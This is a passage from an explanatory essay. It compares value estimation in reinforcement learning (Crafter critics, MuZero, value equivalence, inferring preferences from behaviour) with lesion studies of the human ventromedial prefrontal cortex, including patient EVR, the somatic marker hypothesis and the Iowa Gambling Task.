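| Diamond | Highest with both diamond and iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 96% |
| Iron | Highest with both iron and stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 88% |
| Plant | Ripe plant above unripe plant | 1,883 | 99% |
| Water | Visible water adds most when health and water level are both low | 9,473 | 82% |
| Food | Visible cow adds most when health and food level are both low | 9,692 | 83% |
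| Inventory | Late-game inventory lowers the estimate in early and late scenes | 10,000 pairs | 89% |

The inventory result makes sense because each achievement gives points only once. The agent has no memory, but a full inventory indicates that it has already collected most of the available points.

The agent also ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava, because of its reward function. Once few achievements are left, most of the remaining points come from regaining health, which the agent must first lose. Discounting makes the later gain smaller than the earlier loss, while dying in lava carries no penalty. Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a 2-point penalty for dying. It stopped walking into lava and got better at the two hardest tasks, collecting diamonds and eating plants. Changing the reward function therefore changed what the agent could do, though perhaps only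 because living longer gave it more time.

The study covers a single training run of the main agent. The diamond test used moments just before the agent collected a diamond, so it doesn't show whether the critic is right about distant diamonds. To remove a diamond, the researchers replaced it with stone, which the player can also mine. They also report that the method works badly for common materials. The critic usually gives a lower estimate to a scene with stone when the player has the wooden pickaxe needed to mine it, because a fuller inventory lowers its estimates in general.

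Naderi and colleagues' tests support the claim that the critic's estimates depend on the game's rules, but they can't establish the conclusion that the critic contains an implicit world model. A critic outputs a single number and can't predict the next state. Diamonds bring points only when the player also has the pickaxe, so the critic could have learned the combination as one pattern that goes with reward, without predicting what mining does. An engineer who discarded this critic to give the agent new goals would also discard its knowledge of the rules. The same would apply to value estimates inside language models.

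### World models trained to predict reward

World models can also depend on rewards. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that plans with a world model it has learned. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, was given the rules of each game. MuZero played Go, chess and shogi as well as AlphaZero, and achieved the best average score of any program at the time on 57 Atari video games.

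MuZero converts the board or screen into a *hidden state*, a set of numbers inside the network. For each action it considers, its model computes a new hidden state and an immediate reward. Another part of the network then predicts the value of that hidden state and the probabilities of good next actions. In board games, MuZero runs 800 such simulations per move. During training it follows a recorded game, predicts five steps ahead, and minimises

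$$\sum_{k=0}^{5} \left[ \ell^r(u_k, r_k) + \ell^v(z_k, v_k) + \ell^p(\pi_k, p_k) \right]$$

plus a term that keeps the network's weights small. Each $\ell$ measures an error. The first compares the observed reward $u$ with the predicted reward $r$. The second compares $z$, the result of the game or an estimate of later reward, with the predicted value $v$. The third compares the action probabilities that the search arrived at, $\pi$, with the predicted ones, $p$. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the transitions themselves have no target. Nothing in the formula compares a hidden state with the real next position, so the model has to be right about the world only where rewards, values and good moves depend on it.

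Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea a precise form. A *Bellman update* is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, calculated for some policy $\pi$ and some function $v$ that gives each next state a value. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if they produce the same updates for every combination of the two:

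$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi, \; v \in \mathcal{V}$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the update under one model and $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}$ the update under the other.

Suppose cutlery lands in the sink quietly half the time and loudly half the time. If both outcomes are worth 10, a model that always predicts a quiet landing still gives the correct average of 10. After the baby arrives, a loud landing is worth 0, so the true average falls to 5, but the model still gives 10. The model is therefore value equivalent to the real kitchen only for the old goal.

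Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and functions, until only the true model remains. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 360 free numbers. By their bound, requiring correct updates for five independent functions under four independent policies can leave up to 200 free dimensions, while requiring them for ten functions leaves none. Training a world model to serve many different goals therefore makes it more usable for goals nobody has thought of yet.

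The reason to train for fewer goals is efficiency. In three small test environments, Grimm and colleagues found that value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict transitions as accurately as possible, especially when the models had little capacity. JEPA is the opposite approach, since the basic training of its world models uses no reward.

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on three simple games, Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout, and compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for sequences of actions with the actual rewards. Predictions were almost exact over short sequences. The errors grew with length, even for the agent's own behaviour, and were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

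MuZero normally avoids much of this error because its search favours actions to which its policy network assigns high probability. These probabilities are its *proposal distribution*, which determines how often the planner proposes each option before evaluating it. To test the world model by itself, He and colleagues replaced them with equal probabilities for all actions, and replaced the value network with simulated play. Planning then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and did much worse in Cart Pole than the same search with the real game as its model.

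In these games, the world model was reliable mainly for the kind of plan the planner already tended to propose. A new reward function would require different plans, for which the model is least accurate. The study by He and colleagues varied the behaviour but not the reward, so this is an inference from their results. The weakness may also be smaller in other games. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for up to 10 seconds per move, compared with about 0.1 seconds in training, and it still matched AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules.

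### Planners and rewards inferred from behaviour

Engineers know a robot's reward function if they wrote it. Nobody has written down a person's, so researchers try to infer it from what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2018, proved that behaviour alone can't settle the matter. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. $R$ is the reward function, and $p$ is a planner in a broad sense that covers all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The planner turns the reward function into a policy:

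$$\pi = p(R)$$

An observer sees only the policy $\pi$, and many pairs of planner and evaluator produce the same policy. Suppose Maria always takes tea when offered tea or coffee.

| Maria's planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Picks tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

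Watching her for longer doesn't help. If she switches to coffee when the tea is cold, she may like hot drinks, or hate hot drinks and choose what she hates, or follow a fixed rule with an extra clause. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what she would do in every possible situation, and all three explanations still fit. But they could lead an assistant to do opposite things. If it accepted that she chooses what she hates, it would bring her coffee.

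When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. Adding a few lines to the program for any pair that fits Maria's behaviour gives a program that calculates her policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. The three kinds of pair in the table are hardly longer than the policy, because a program can build each of them from it in a few lines. Turning her true pair into its negative also takes only two minus signs. But a realistic account has to include which of her choices are mistakes and how strong each bias is, so it is probably longer than all three. They support this last step with informal arguments and call it a conjecture.

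This problem matters for an assistant even though a similar one may arise in physics. Physicists split their theories into laws and initial conditions, and a simple program for predicting events might not split them that way. That doesn't matter to a physicist who only wants predictions. But an assistant needs $R$ itself, because it has to act in situations where Maria's own choices would be mistaken.

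Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about the planner. The usual one is *noisy rationality*, the assumption that people choose better options more often but not always. RLHF already relies on it when it converts the difference between two reward-model scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other. If Maria takes tea 73% of the time, the same formula scores tea one point above coffee, which rules out both the negative rewards and the absence of preferences.

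The assumption fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If raters keep choosing longer answers because length looks like care, the reward model will score longer answers higher, as if people valued length itself. Some methods therefore allow for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Another method, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, starts from noisy rationality and then adapts to a person's systematic errors. Observation alone can't supply the assumptions these methods need, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions of this kind, since people often agree about what somebody else wants. They call these assumptions *normative* because they express beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

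Looking inside the agent can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice plays poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident manner that he will win. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact opposites, but she takes the same action. Someone who could see her algorithm could tell the cases apart, because it calculates her chance of winning from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behaviour in the second. But this works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" has that meaning, and the signals in a brain have no labels.

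## Patients who reason well and choose badly after frontal damage

If planning and evaluation depend on separate parts of the brain, some injuries should harm one and spare the other. Damage to the vmPFC seems to harm evaluation and spare planning. Some people with this damage can describe their options and the likely consequences as well as anyone, but still make ruinous choices.

### Patient EVR

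Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published the best-known case in 1985. Their patient, EVR, had been careful and responsible at work and at home. At 35 he had an operation to remove a brain tumour, which left him with damage to the vmPFC on both sides. Scans showed nothing wrong with the rest of his brain.

*Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that EVR then lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganised, started a business that went bankrupt, saw his marriage end, and eventually had to move in with his parents. He had put all his savings into the business against the advice of family and friends, and his partner in it was a man his old company had fired. He also struggled with small decisions. In a description quoted by Messimeris and colleagues, he discussed each restaurant's seating plan, menu and atmosphere for hours,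 drove to each to see how busy it was, and still couldn't choose one.

His scores on intelligence tests were superior, so some people thought he was malingering. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) lists other tests he passed. He scored perfectly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people use feedback to work out how to sort cards and must notice when the rule changes. He also made no errors in judging how recently or how often something had occurred, and his working memory was intact.

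In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR had lost his knowledge of social life. They described awkward situations, such as a bank teller handing a customer too much money, and asked what a person could do and what would happen next. They also gave him ethical dilemmas. EVR did about as well as healthy people. In his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, where EVR appears as "Elliot", Damasio recalls that in one session EVR came up with many workable options and then said he still wouldn't know what to do.

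This looks like a planner without an evaluator. If the table-clearing robot could predict how likely each plan was to break the glass but had no scores to compare, listing more plans or predicting their results in more detail would not help it choose. EVR's difficulty choosing a restaurant resembles this.

Other facts about EVR fit less well with the idea that he had no evaluator. An agent without one would have no reason to prefer a risky business to a savings account, but EVR put everything he had into the business. He could also say what was right in an ethical dilemma, so he still had standards he could put into words. Those standards seem to have stopped influencing his own choices.

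His planning may also have been worse than the tests showed. Saver and Damasio gave him the situation and asked for a list, which rarely happens in real life. Schneider and Koenigs describe a less structured test, in which people run errands in a shopping centre. Three patients with frontal damage worked inefficiently and broke the rules, and a later study linked such failures to the vmPFC specifically. In other experiments, vmPFC patients proposed fewer workable solutions to everyday problems than healthy people.

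A gap between stated standards and choices also appears in frontotemporal dementia, a disease that gradually destroys the frontal and temporal lobes. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* (Tavakolan Haghighi, Bertasini and colleagues, 2025) reports that patients rated the wrongness of various acts about as healthy people did. But when researchers asked whether they would push a person off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley and save five others, 90% of patients with the behavioural form of the disease said yes, compared with 45% of healthy people. The disease spreads well beyond the vmPFC, so these results can't show which region is responsible.

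### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio noticed that patients like EVR also showed little emotion in situations that would normally provoke it. He proposed that the two problems have the same cause. Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, argues that people choose with the help of *somatic markers*, bodily signals that they have learned to associate with kinds of situation. ("Somatic" means "of the body".)

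Suppose Anna once lost money to an unreliable business partner, and a similar man now offers her a deal. The hypothesis describes five steps:

1. When Anna lost the money, she felt dread. Her vmPFC stored a link between that kind of situation and that state of her body. Other parts of the cortex stored the facts.
2. The new offer brings the facts back to mind, including her possible answers and what might follow from each. At about the same time, the link in the vmPFC activates regions that produce emotion, such as the amygdala.
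3. Her body reacts, for example with a tight stomach, and her brain registers the change. Damasio calls this the *body loop*. In the *"as if" loop*, the brain regions that represent the body take on the same pattern without any change in the body itself. He suspects that the "as if" loop is now the more common of the two.
4. The feeling occurs together with the image of losing her savings, and marks that outcome as bad. If Anna is aware of the feeling, it works as an alarm. If she isn't, it can still bias her thinking, perhaps through the release of dopamine.
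5. She rejects the deal quickly, or looks at it with suspicion, and reasons carefully only about the options that remain.

Damasio says that without markers, options become "virtually equalized". A person then has to reason through every combination of option and outcome, which is slow and prone to error. This would explain the long deliberation over restaurants. He also describes random and impulsive choice as a related pattern, which would explain the bankruptcy. Because the hypothesis allows for both endless deliberation and rashness, it is hard to use it to predict what a particular patient will do.

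In Damasio's account, the vmPFC stores what a person has learned about kinds of situations, while pain, pleasure and the regulation of the body determine what counts as good or bad. LeCun's architecture has a similar division, in which a critic learns to predict a fixed intrinsic cost. If Damasio is right, vmPFC damage removes something like a critic and leaves the standards of good and bad in place. The markers also act before deliberation has finished, and Damasio thinks they strengthen attention and working memory. So even if the evaluator is a distinct part of the brain, it influences planning before the list of plans is complete.

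Damasio and his colleagues tested part of this by measuring *skin conductance*, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Patients with vmPFC damage on both sides responded normally to loud noises and to taking a deep breath. But unlike healthy people and patients with damage outside the frontal lobes, they didn't respond to pictures of mutilated bodies or social catastrophes. This fits the idea that their bodies can still react but a learned connection to those reactions is missing.

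Somatic markers don't always improve decisions. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, note that patients with vmPFC damage decide better than healthy people on certain tasks, because emotion would have led them to worse choices.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

For years no laboratory test detected the problem that was obvious in EVR's life. Bechara and colleagues designed one for their 1994 study. A player receives $2,000 in play money and tries to make as much profit as possible by turning over cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty, which the player learns about only after turning them over. The game stops after 100 cards, but the player doesn't know this in advance.

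| Deck | Gain per card (dollars) | Gain per ten cards | Penalties per ten cards | Net per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (bad) | 100 | 1,000 | 1,250, in frequent smaller amounts | −250 |
| B (bad) | 100 | 1,000 | 1,250, in rare larger amounts | −250 |
| C (good) | 50 | 500 | 250, in frequent smaller amounts | +250 |
| D (good) | 50 | 500 | 250, in rare larger amounts | +250 |

A player who took all 100 cards from the good decks would gain 2,500 dollars, while one who took them all from the bad decks would lose 2,500, more than the loan. This is very hard to work out during play. Bechara and colleagues asked healthy volunteers with superior memory and intelligence to track the penalties aloud, and even they couldn't give the net result of each deck.

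The study compared 44 healthy people with EVR and six similar patients. The healthy players sampled all the decks, drew repeatedly from the bad ones at first, and then moved to the good ones. EVR and the similar patients also sampled all the decks, but they kept going back to the bad ones and took more cards from them than from the good ones. Nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain played like the healthy group, although several had memory problems. EVR repeated the task after a month, a day after that, and then after six months. He did no better, while healthy people who repeated it improved.

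Bechara and colleagues selected the six patients because they had both vmPFC damage and a record of bad decisions. The study shows that the task detects a problem these patients were known to have, but not how often vmPFC damage causes it.

The patients might have chosen badly because they were too attracted to rewards, too little troubled by penalties, or indifferent to anything beyond the immediate result. To test these explanations, Bechara and colleagues reversed the task so that the penalty came immediately and the reward came later. The patients now responded more to the immediate penalty than to the later reward, which people insensitive to penalties or unusually drawn to rewards would not have done. The researchers concluded that the patients had "myopia" for the future. In 1994 they described this result only as unpublished, and a full report followed in 2000.

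"Myopia" is a questionable description of poor play on the original task, because any penalty arrives on the same card as the gain. The next card from a good deck gains 25 dollars on average, and the next card from a bad deck loses 25. A player who cared only about the next card would still choose a good deck if he had estimated the averages correctly. Poor play could therefore come from a bad estimate, even in somebody who cares about the future as much as anyone.

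### Skin responses before a choice

The somatic marker hypothesis predicts a bodily warning before a bad choice. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) reports skin conductance in seven patients with prefrontal damage and 12 healthy people during a card game. In Damasio's summary, healthy players began to respond strongly in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck, and these responses grew as the game went on. The vmPFC patients had no such responses before choosing, though they responded normally when they lost money.

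That contrast is the best evidence that vmPFC damage removes the ability to predict how bad an outcome will be, while sparing the ability to register it as bad once it happens. The patients still reacted physically to losing money, so losses had some meaning for them, but they did not react to the prospect of a loss. The robot would be in a similar position if its critic failed while its reward function still penalised broken glasses.

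In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) then tested whether the warning comes before conscious knowledge. Ten healthy people and six patients played while the researchers recorded their skin responses and stopped them after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask what they knew and felt about the game.

Healthy players didn't know which decks were riskier until about card 50, when they began to express a hunch. Their anticipatory skin responses and their shift towards the good decks had started before then. By about card 80, seven of the ten could explain which decks were bad and why. The other three never worked out the game but still chose well. Three of the six patients also worked it out, but they kept choosing the bad decks and showed no anticipatory skin responses.

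Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious signals can guide good choices before a person has the relevant knowledge, and that knowledge without such signals may not be enough to choose well. Critics have mostly attacked the first conclusion. The second is more relevant to the separation of planning from evaluation, but the evidence for it comes from three patients.

### How much healthy players know

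Open questions such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game" can miss knowledge that people hold but don't volunteer. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) therefore repeated the task with healthy students. Twenty answered the original questions, and another 20 answered more specific ones. The second group rated each deck, named the deck they would choose if they could use only one for the rest of the game, and estimated each deck's gains and penalties.

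Maia and McClelland used each player's estimates to calculate what that player should expect from a deck. If a player said that a deck paid 100 dollars per card and charged an average of 250 dollars on five cards out of ten, the expected result was 100 − 0.5 × 250 = −25 dollars per card. Maia and McClelland also judged choices by the results each player had seen so far. This matters because the cards are in a fixed order, and the "bad" decks give the best net results early in the game.

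At every point from card 20 onward, most of the students who answered the specific questions could identify one of the best decks. Nearly everyone who chose well also showed knowledge that would justify the choice. The students reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. Those who answered the original questions gave results like those of 1997, which suggests that these questions had missed much of what people knew. Maia and McClelland also point out that the 1997 evidence that people chose well before they had any hunch was not statistically significant.

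Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005 that the hypothesis concerns whether an emotional signal, conscious or unconscious, assists a decision. They asked why patients who knew which decks were bad had no skin responses, if such responses simply follow from knowledge. They added that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and measured no skin responses. And if students know the right strategy better than they follow it, knowledge doesn't guarantee good choices even in a healthy brain.

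The reply defends the claim that knowledge isn't sufficient for choosing well, but it gives little reason to believe that healthy people choose well before they know anything, a claim that Maia and McClelland's results make unnecessary for this task. Those results don't explain why vmPFC patients can report that a deck has turned bad and still choose it, which Maia and McClelland themselves called a fascinating question.

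### Reversal learning

The bad decks look best early on, so players first learn to prefer them and then have to unlearn that preference. *Reversal learning* is the ability to change a learned choice when the rewards change. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested whether a problem with reversal learning could explain the patients' poor play. They reordered the cards so that the bad decks produced losses from the start and players had no early preference to overcome. Patients with vmPFC damage then played about as well as healthy people. Patients with damage to the *dorsolateral prefrontal cortex*, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, did badly on both the original and reordered versions.

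This is a serious problem for the idea that these patients have no evaluator. The decks still had uncertain payoffs, and players still had to weigh large gains against larger losses. If the patients could do that, they could form value estimates and act on them. They had difficulty revising an estimate.

Bechara and colleagues replied that reversal requires a signal to stop, and that this signal is a somatic marker. That may be true, but then the objection and the hypothesis both predict that vmPFC patients will fail to reverse, which makes the two impossible to distinguish. Two of their other points are stronger. Many vmPFC patients do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which also requires people to abandon a rule that used to work, so the patients have no general inability to change course. The patients also leave a bad deck after a large loss, as healthy people do, but return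 to it sooner and more often.

The quick return suggests a problem with memory for outcomes. Julie Stout and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to patients' choices and concluded that the latest outcome influenced those choices more than the whole history of the game did. Suppose a bad deck pays 100 dollars on every card but charges 1,250 dollars on one card in ten. A player who weighs all ten cards equally will see an average loss of 25 dollars per card, but one who stops counting the penalty after a few cards will see only the 100-dollar payments, which are twice as large as those from the good decks.

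Most studies in Messimeris and colleagues' review also found that vmPFC patients had trouble with reversal tasks. The patients learned about as well as other people when each choice always led to the same reward. Results were mixed when choices were rewarded only some of the time, and damage on both sides of the brain may be necessary for a reliable effect.

### Whether the bodily signals cause the choices

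Dunn, Lawrence and Tim Dalgleish reviewed the whole hypothesis in 2006 and noted that the evidence for it came largely from the gambling task. They accepted the criticism that players can understand the task better than its designers had assumed, and added that the skin responses are open to several interpretations. A response before a risky card might be a warning, or it might reflect the player's knowledge of the risk or the larger sums at stake. They concluded that the hypothesis needed stronger evidence, but did not claim that it had been refuted.

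Their most important complaint was that there was little evidence that signals from the body *cause* better choices. Patients with spinal cord injuries receive less information from the body, and patients with pure autonomic failure produce hardly any of the usual bodily reactions. Small studies found that both groups could play the gambling task normally. Damasio answers that the brain can simulate a bodily reaction without signals from the body, through what he calls an "as if" loop. But a simulation entirely inside the brain is hard to distinguish from an ordinary value estimate, so calling it "somatic" adds little.

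As evidence, the missing skin responses of vmPFC patients have the same weakness. Damasio points out that the vmPFC is the only known frontal region that sends connections to the centres that control bodily responses. An injury there could therefore stop a person from sweating before a risky choice and, independently, make the choice worse.

The finding that vmPFC patients do badly on the gambling task is better supported than the explanation for it. Schneider and Koenigs cite studies from 2015 and 2016 that replicated the finding, and others that found the problem to be stable over time. They also describe a 2012 study by Jan Gläscher and colleagues, who tested 344 patients with brain damage and mapped which injuries were associated with which impairments. Poor results on the gambling task were most strongly associated with damage to the vmPFC, while poor results on tests of *executive function*,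 which covers abilities such as planning and switching between tasks, were associated with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex.

These maps support some structural separation between what standard tests measure and what the gambling task measures. But Messimeris and colleagues stress that damage outside the vmPFC also leads to poor play, and that the task is difficult to interpret because it mixes certain gains, uncertain losses and an apparent reversal. Poor working memory is one likely reason dorsolateral patients play badly, since players have to keep track of four decks. A low score can therefore come from a weak planner or a faulty evaluator.

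The evidence from frontotemporal dementia is similarly mixed. Tavakolan Haghighi and colleagues describe a study that divided patients by whether their scores on standard tests were normal or low. Both groups did worse than healthy people in the later part of the gambling task, when players should have learned which decks were good, and neither group did worse than the other. But in another study, patients with relatively good general abilities played about as well as healthy people, and some improved during the task.

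A person can reason well and still choose badly, as the patient EVR did, often after damage to the vmPFC. The evidence fits an evaluator that is slow to revise its forecasts better than an agent that has lost its values. The gambling task can't distinguish between these explanations because players must learn what the options are worth while choosing between them. Later experiments removed the need for learning by asking patients about things they already liked or disliked, and found that their preferences were less consistent than other people's.

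## What later lesion experiments found about value and choice

If the brain has a separate evaluator, a person who lost only that part to an injury should still be able to list options and predict their results, but should choose among them at random. If values and abilities are entangled, an injury that disturbs a person's preferences should also damage their reasoning. Unlike the gambling task, later experiments isolated one operation at a time, such as comparing two foods or giving up an action whose reward has lost its appeal.

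### Consistency of preferences

In *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011) asked people to choose between bundles of real food. They tested 11 patients with vmPFC damage and 26 healthy people, but excluded two of the patients and four of the healthy people. The foods were familiar, so nobody had to learn what they were worth.

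A set of preferences can be inconsistent even though no single preference can be wrong. Suppose Anna picks three chocolate bars when she could have had six boxes of juice, and later picks three boxes of juice when she could have had six chocolate bars. If she always prefers more of each, her first choice implies that she prefers three bars to three boxes, and her second implies the opposite. Economists call the rule she broke the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*. A set of choices obeys it exactly when someone who always picks the option with the highest value could have made them.

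The patients were more likely than the healthy people to break the rule, and Camille and colleagues concluded that the region is critical for choosing what one values most. But Anna may have changed her mind between the two choices, in which case she would break the rule even if she picked what she valued most each time.

People with vmPFC damage also make less accurate choices between simple options, where accuracy means agreement with their own preferences. In *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed of value-based preference judgments*, Henri-Bhargava and colleagues (2012) compared 15 people with vmPFC damage, eight with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and 23 healthy people. The vmPFC patients were less accurate but no slower, so they didn't have EVR's trouble reaching a decision.

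Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, tested *transitivity* to find out whether such patients' preferences are contradictory or merely changeable. Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice also prefers tea to juice. If that person instead reliably chose juice over tea, their preferences would be circular. They would always prefer another drink to the one they had, so a trader could keep charging them a little to swap.

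Someone who once chooses A over B, B over C and C over A doesn't necessarily have intransitive preferences, because they may have wavered on one of the choices. Yu and colleagues therefore presented each choice 15 times. They used five items in each of three categories (artworks, brands of chocolate bar and gambles) and tested all ten possible pairs within each category. They picked artworks and chocolate bars that people value about equally, and gambles with the same average payoff.

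Their test allows people to change their minds. It assumes that a person consults some complete ranking at each choice, but that the ranking may differ from one choice to the next. The percentages must then satisfy

$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) - P(A \text{ over } C) \leq 1$$

Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 90% of the time and coffee over juice 80% of the time. They rank coffee above tea at most 10% of the time, and juice above coffee at most 20% of the time. That leaves at least 70% of the time when they rank tea first, coffee second and juice third, so they should pick tea over juice at least that often. If they picked tea over juice only 30% of the time, changes of mind couldn't explain the result.

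None of the vmPFC patients significantly violated this condition in any category. Some of the other participants did, mostly when choosing between gambles.

| Group | People | Cyclical choices | Noise in the decision model | People who violated transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vmPFC damage | 13 | 9.93% | 0.12 | 0 |
| Other frontal damage | 10 | 9.09% | 0.07 | 1 |
| Healthy | 20 | 5.71% | 0.09 | 4 |

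The noise figures come from a *drift diffusion model*, which treats a decision as a running total that moves towards one option or the other until it reaches a threshold. The total drifts towards the better option, while random noise moves it in either direction. The strength of the drift did not differ significantly between the groups, but the vmPFC patients had more noise. They were also faster than healthy people when they chose an item they usually ranked lower, averaging 4.8 seconds compared with 6.4, as the model predicts for a noisier process.

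The cyclical choices come from a separate set of items, in which each pair appeared once, and the evidence here is less clear. People with other frontal damage made almost as many cyclical choices as the vmPFC patients but had the least noise, so this kind of noise can't explain their cycles. The difference in noise between vmPFC patients and healthy people was also only just significant.

The transitivity test also can't rule out random choice. Someone who tossed a coin every time would have percentages near 50 for every pair, which easily satisfy the condition. The percentages themselves are better evidence against random choice. Yu and colleagues list them for the four patients with the most cyclical choices, and three of the four chose one item over another at least 14 times out of 15 in several pairs. A coin would land on a particular side that often in only about one of every 2,000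 sets of 15 tosses. The fourth patient was closer to chance, with percentages between 53 and 73 for artworks.

The household robot would behave like most of these patients if its evaluator still worked but was noisy. If each score varied randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the robot would still choose two trips, which scored 7.7, over one stack, which scored 3, about 95% of the time. With scores of 8.4 and 7.7, it would choose the worse plan about 40% of the time.

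### Acting on a changed value

Stable preferences are of little use to somebody who can't act on them when circumstances change. Reber, Feinstein and colleagues (2017), in *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making*, tested this with a method from research on animals called *outcome devaluation*. They compared six vmPFC patients with healthy people and with patients who had damage to the temporal lobe. Manohar and Akam (2017), in *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires*, describe the procedure:

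1. Participants learned that one key made a vending machine deliver capsules of a sweet food, and another key made a second machine deliver a savoury food. They liked the two foods about equally.
2. They pressed the keys freely to collect as much of each food as they wanted to eat afterwards.
3. They received a bowl of one of the foods and ate as much of it as they could.
4. They pressed the keys freely again, knowing that they would have to eat everything they collected.

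After eating one food until they were full, healthy people and patients with temporal-lobe damage pressed the key for that food less often. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) pressed it as often as before, even though they, like the other participants, rated the food as less desirable.

The result depends on the difference between two kinds of value estimate. A *cached value* is a stored average of how good an option has been. A *context-specific value* is an estimate, made at the time of choice, of how good the option is in the present situation. A key that has delivered tasty crisps 50 times keeps its high cached value even when the person is full. To work out its context-specific value, the person has to remember that the key brings crisps and take into account that they don't want any more.

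The patients had learned what the keys did and could still judge that crisps were now unappealing, but they apparently failed to combine the two. This complicates the comparison of vmPFC damage to the loss of a critic, because a critic stores estimates learned from past rewards, and the patients seem to have kept relying on such estimates.

Manohar and Akam criticise the design because the machines still delivered capsules during the final test, whereas animal experiments normally withhold rewards at that stage. Healthy participants could have pressed a key, seen the unwanted food arrive and learned during the test to press it less. The patients' problem might therefore be a general difficulty in changing learned behaviour, which would also explain their trouble with reversal learning. Manohar and Akam suggest a control experiment in which one key stops delivering food. If vmPFC patients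 kept pressing that key too, their difficulty would not be specific to changes in what they want.

### Biases that become weaker

Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, found that losing part of an evaluator can remove some mistakes from choices. They tested 16 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex on one side of the brain, 33 healthy people, and MJ, a 59-year-old man with a rare case of vmPFC damage on both sides and no visible damage elsewhere. MJ had held down a job since his injury 29 years earlier, but he could take more than half an hour to choose from a menu.

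Players chose one of two coloured squares, then bet on it at a level from 1 to 5. Each colour won either 30% or 70% of the time, and its chances switched about every 12 rounds, independently of the other colour's. The best bet therefore depended only on the chosen colour's chance of winning. If both colours were winning 70% of the time, a player should have bet high on either one.

Healthy players departed from this rule in two ways. They bet less when the other colour was also good, as if they were betting on having made the right choice rather than on winning. Their bets also stayed close to the previous bet. The patients with one-sided damage hardly lowered their bets when the other colour was good, and their previous bets influenced them less. MJ lowered his bets as much as healthy people did when the other colour was good, but his previous bet influenced him less, and he adjusted his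 bets more to his colour's chances.

MJ won £114, more than anybody else, while healthy players won about £14 on average. His advantage came from betting high at the right times. He didn't pick winning colours significantly more often than healthy players did (57% of the time compared with 52%), and there was little room to do so. If each colour is in its good phase half the time, even a player who always knows the better colour will win only 60% of rounds.

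The patients with one-sided damage won only about £8 on average. They had weaker biases but bet more than healthy people whatever the odds, so "more rational" describes how they set their bets from one round to the next, not how well they did overall. Calling it a bias to stay close to the previous bet also depends on a mathematical model of what each player had learned, and that model predicted 77% of choices. If players knew something about the odds that the model missed, that knowledge would affect consecutive bets and look like a bias.

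*Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* reports a similar benefit in another experiment. People tend to stay with a chosen goal after it would be better to switch. Among 23 patients with damage in various parts of the brain, damage to the vmPFC predicted less of this tendency. The statistical evidence was weak, since the cluster of brain locations that showed the effect was only slightly larger than the minimum the researchers required.

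MJ's success was not typical of people with vmPFC damage. In *Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Patients with Posterior Parietal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Injury* (Studer, Manes and colleagues, 2013), 13 vmPFC patients were worse than 22 healthy people at adjusting their behaviour in a roulette betting task.

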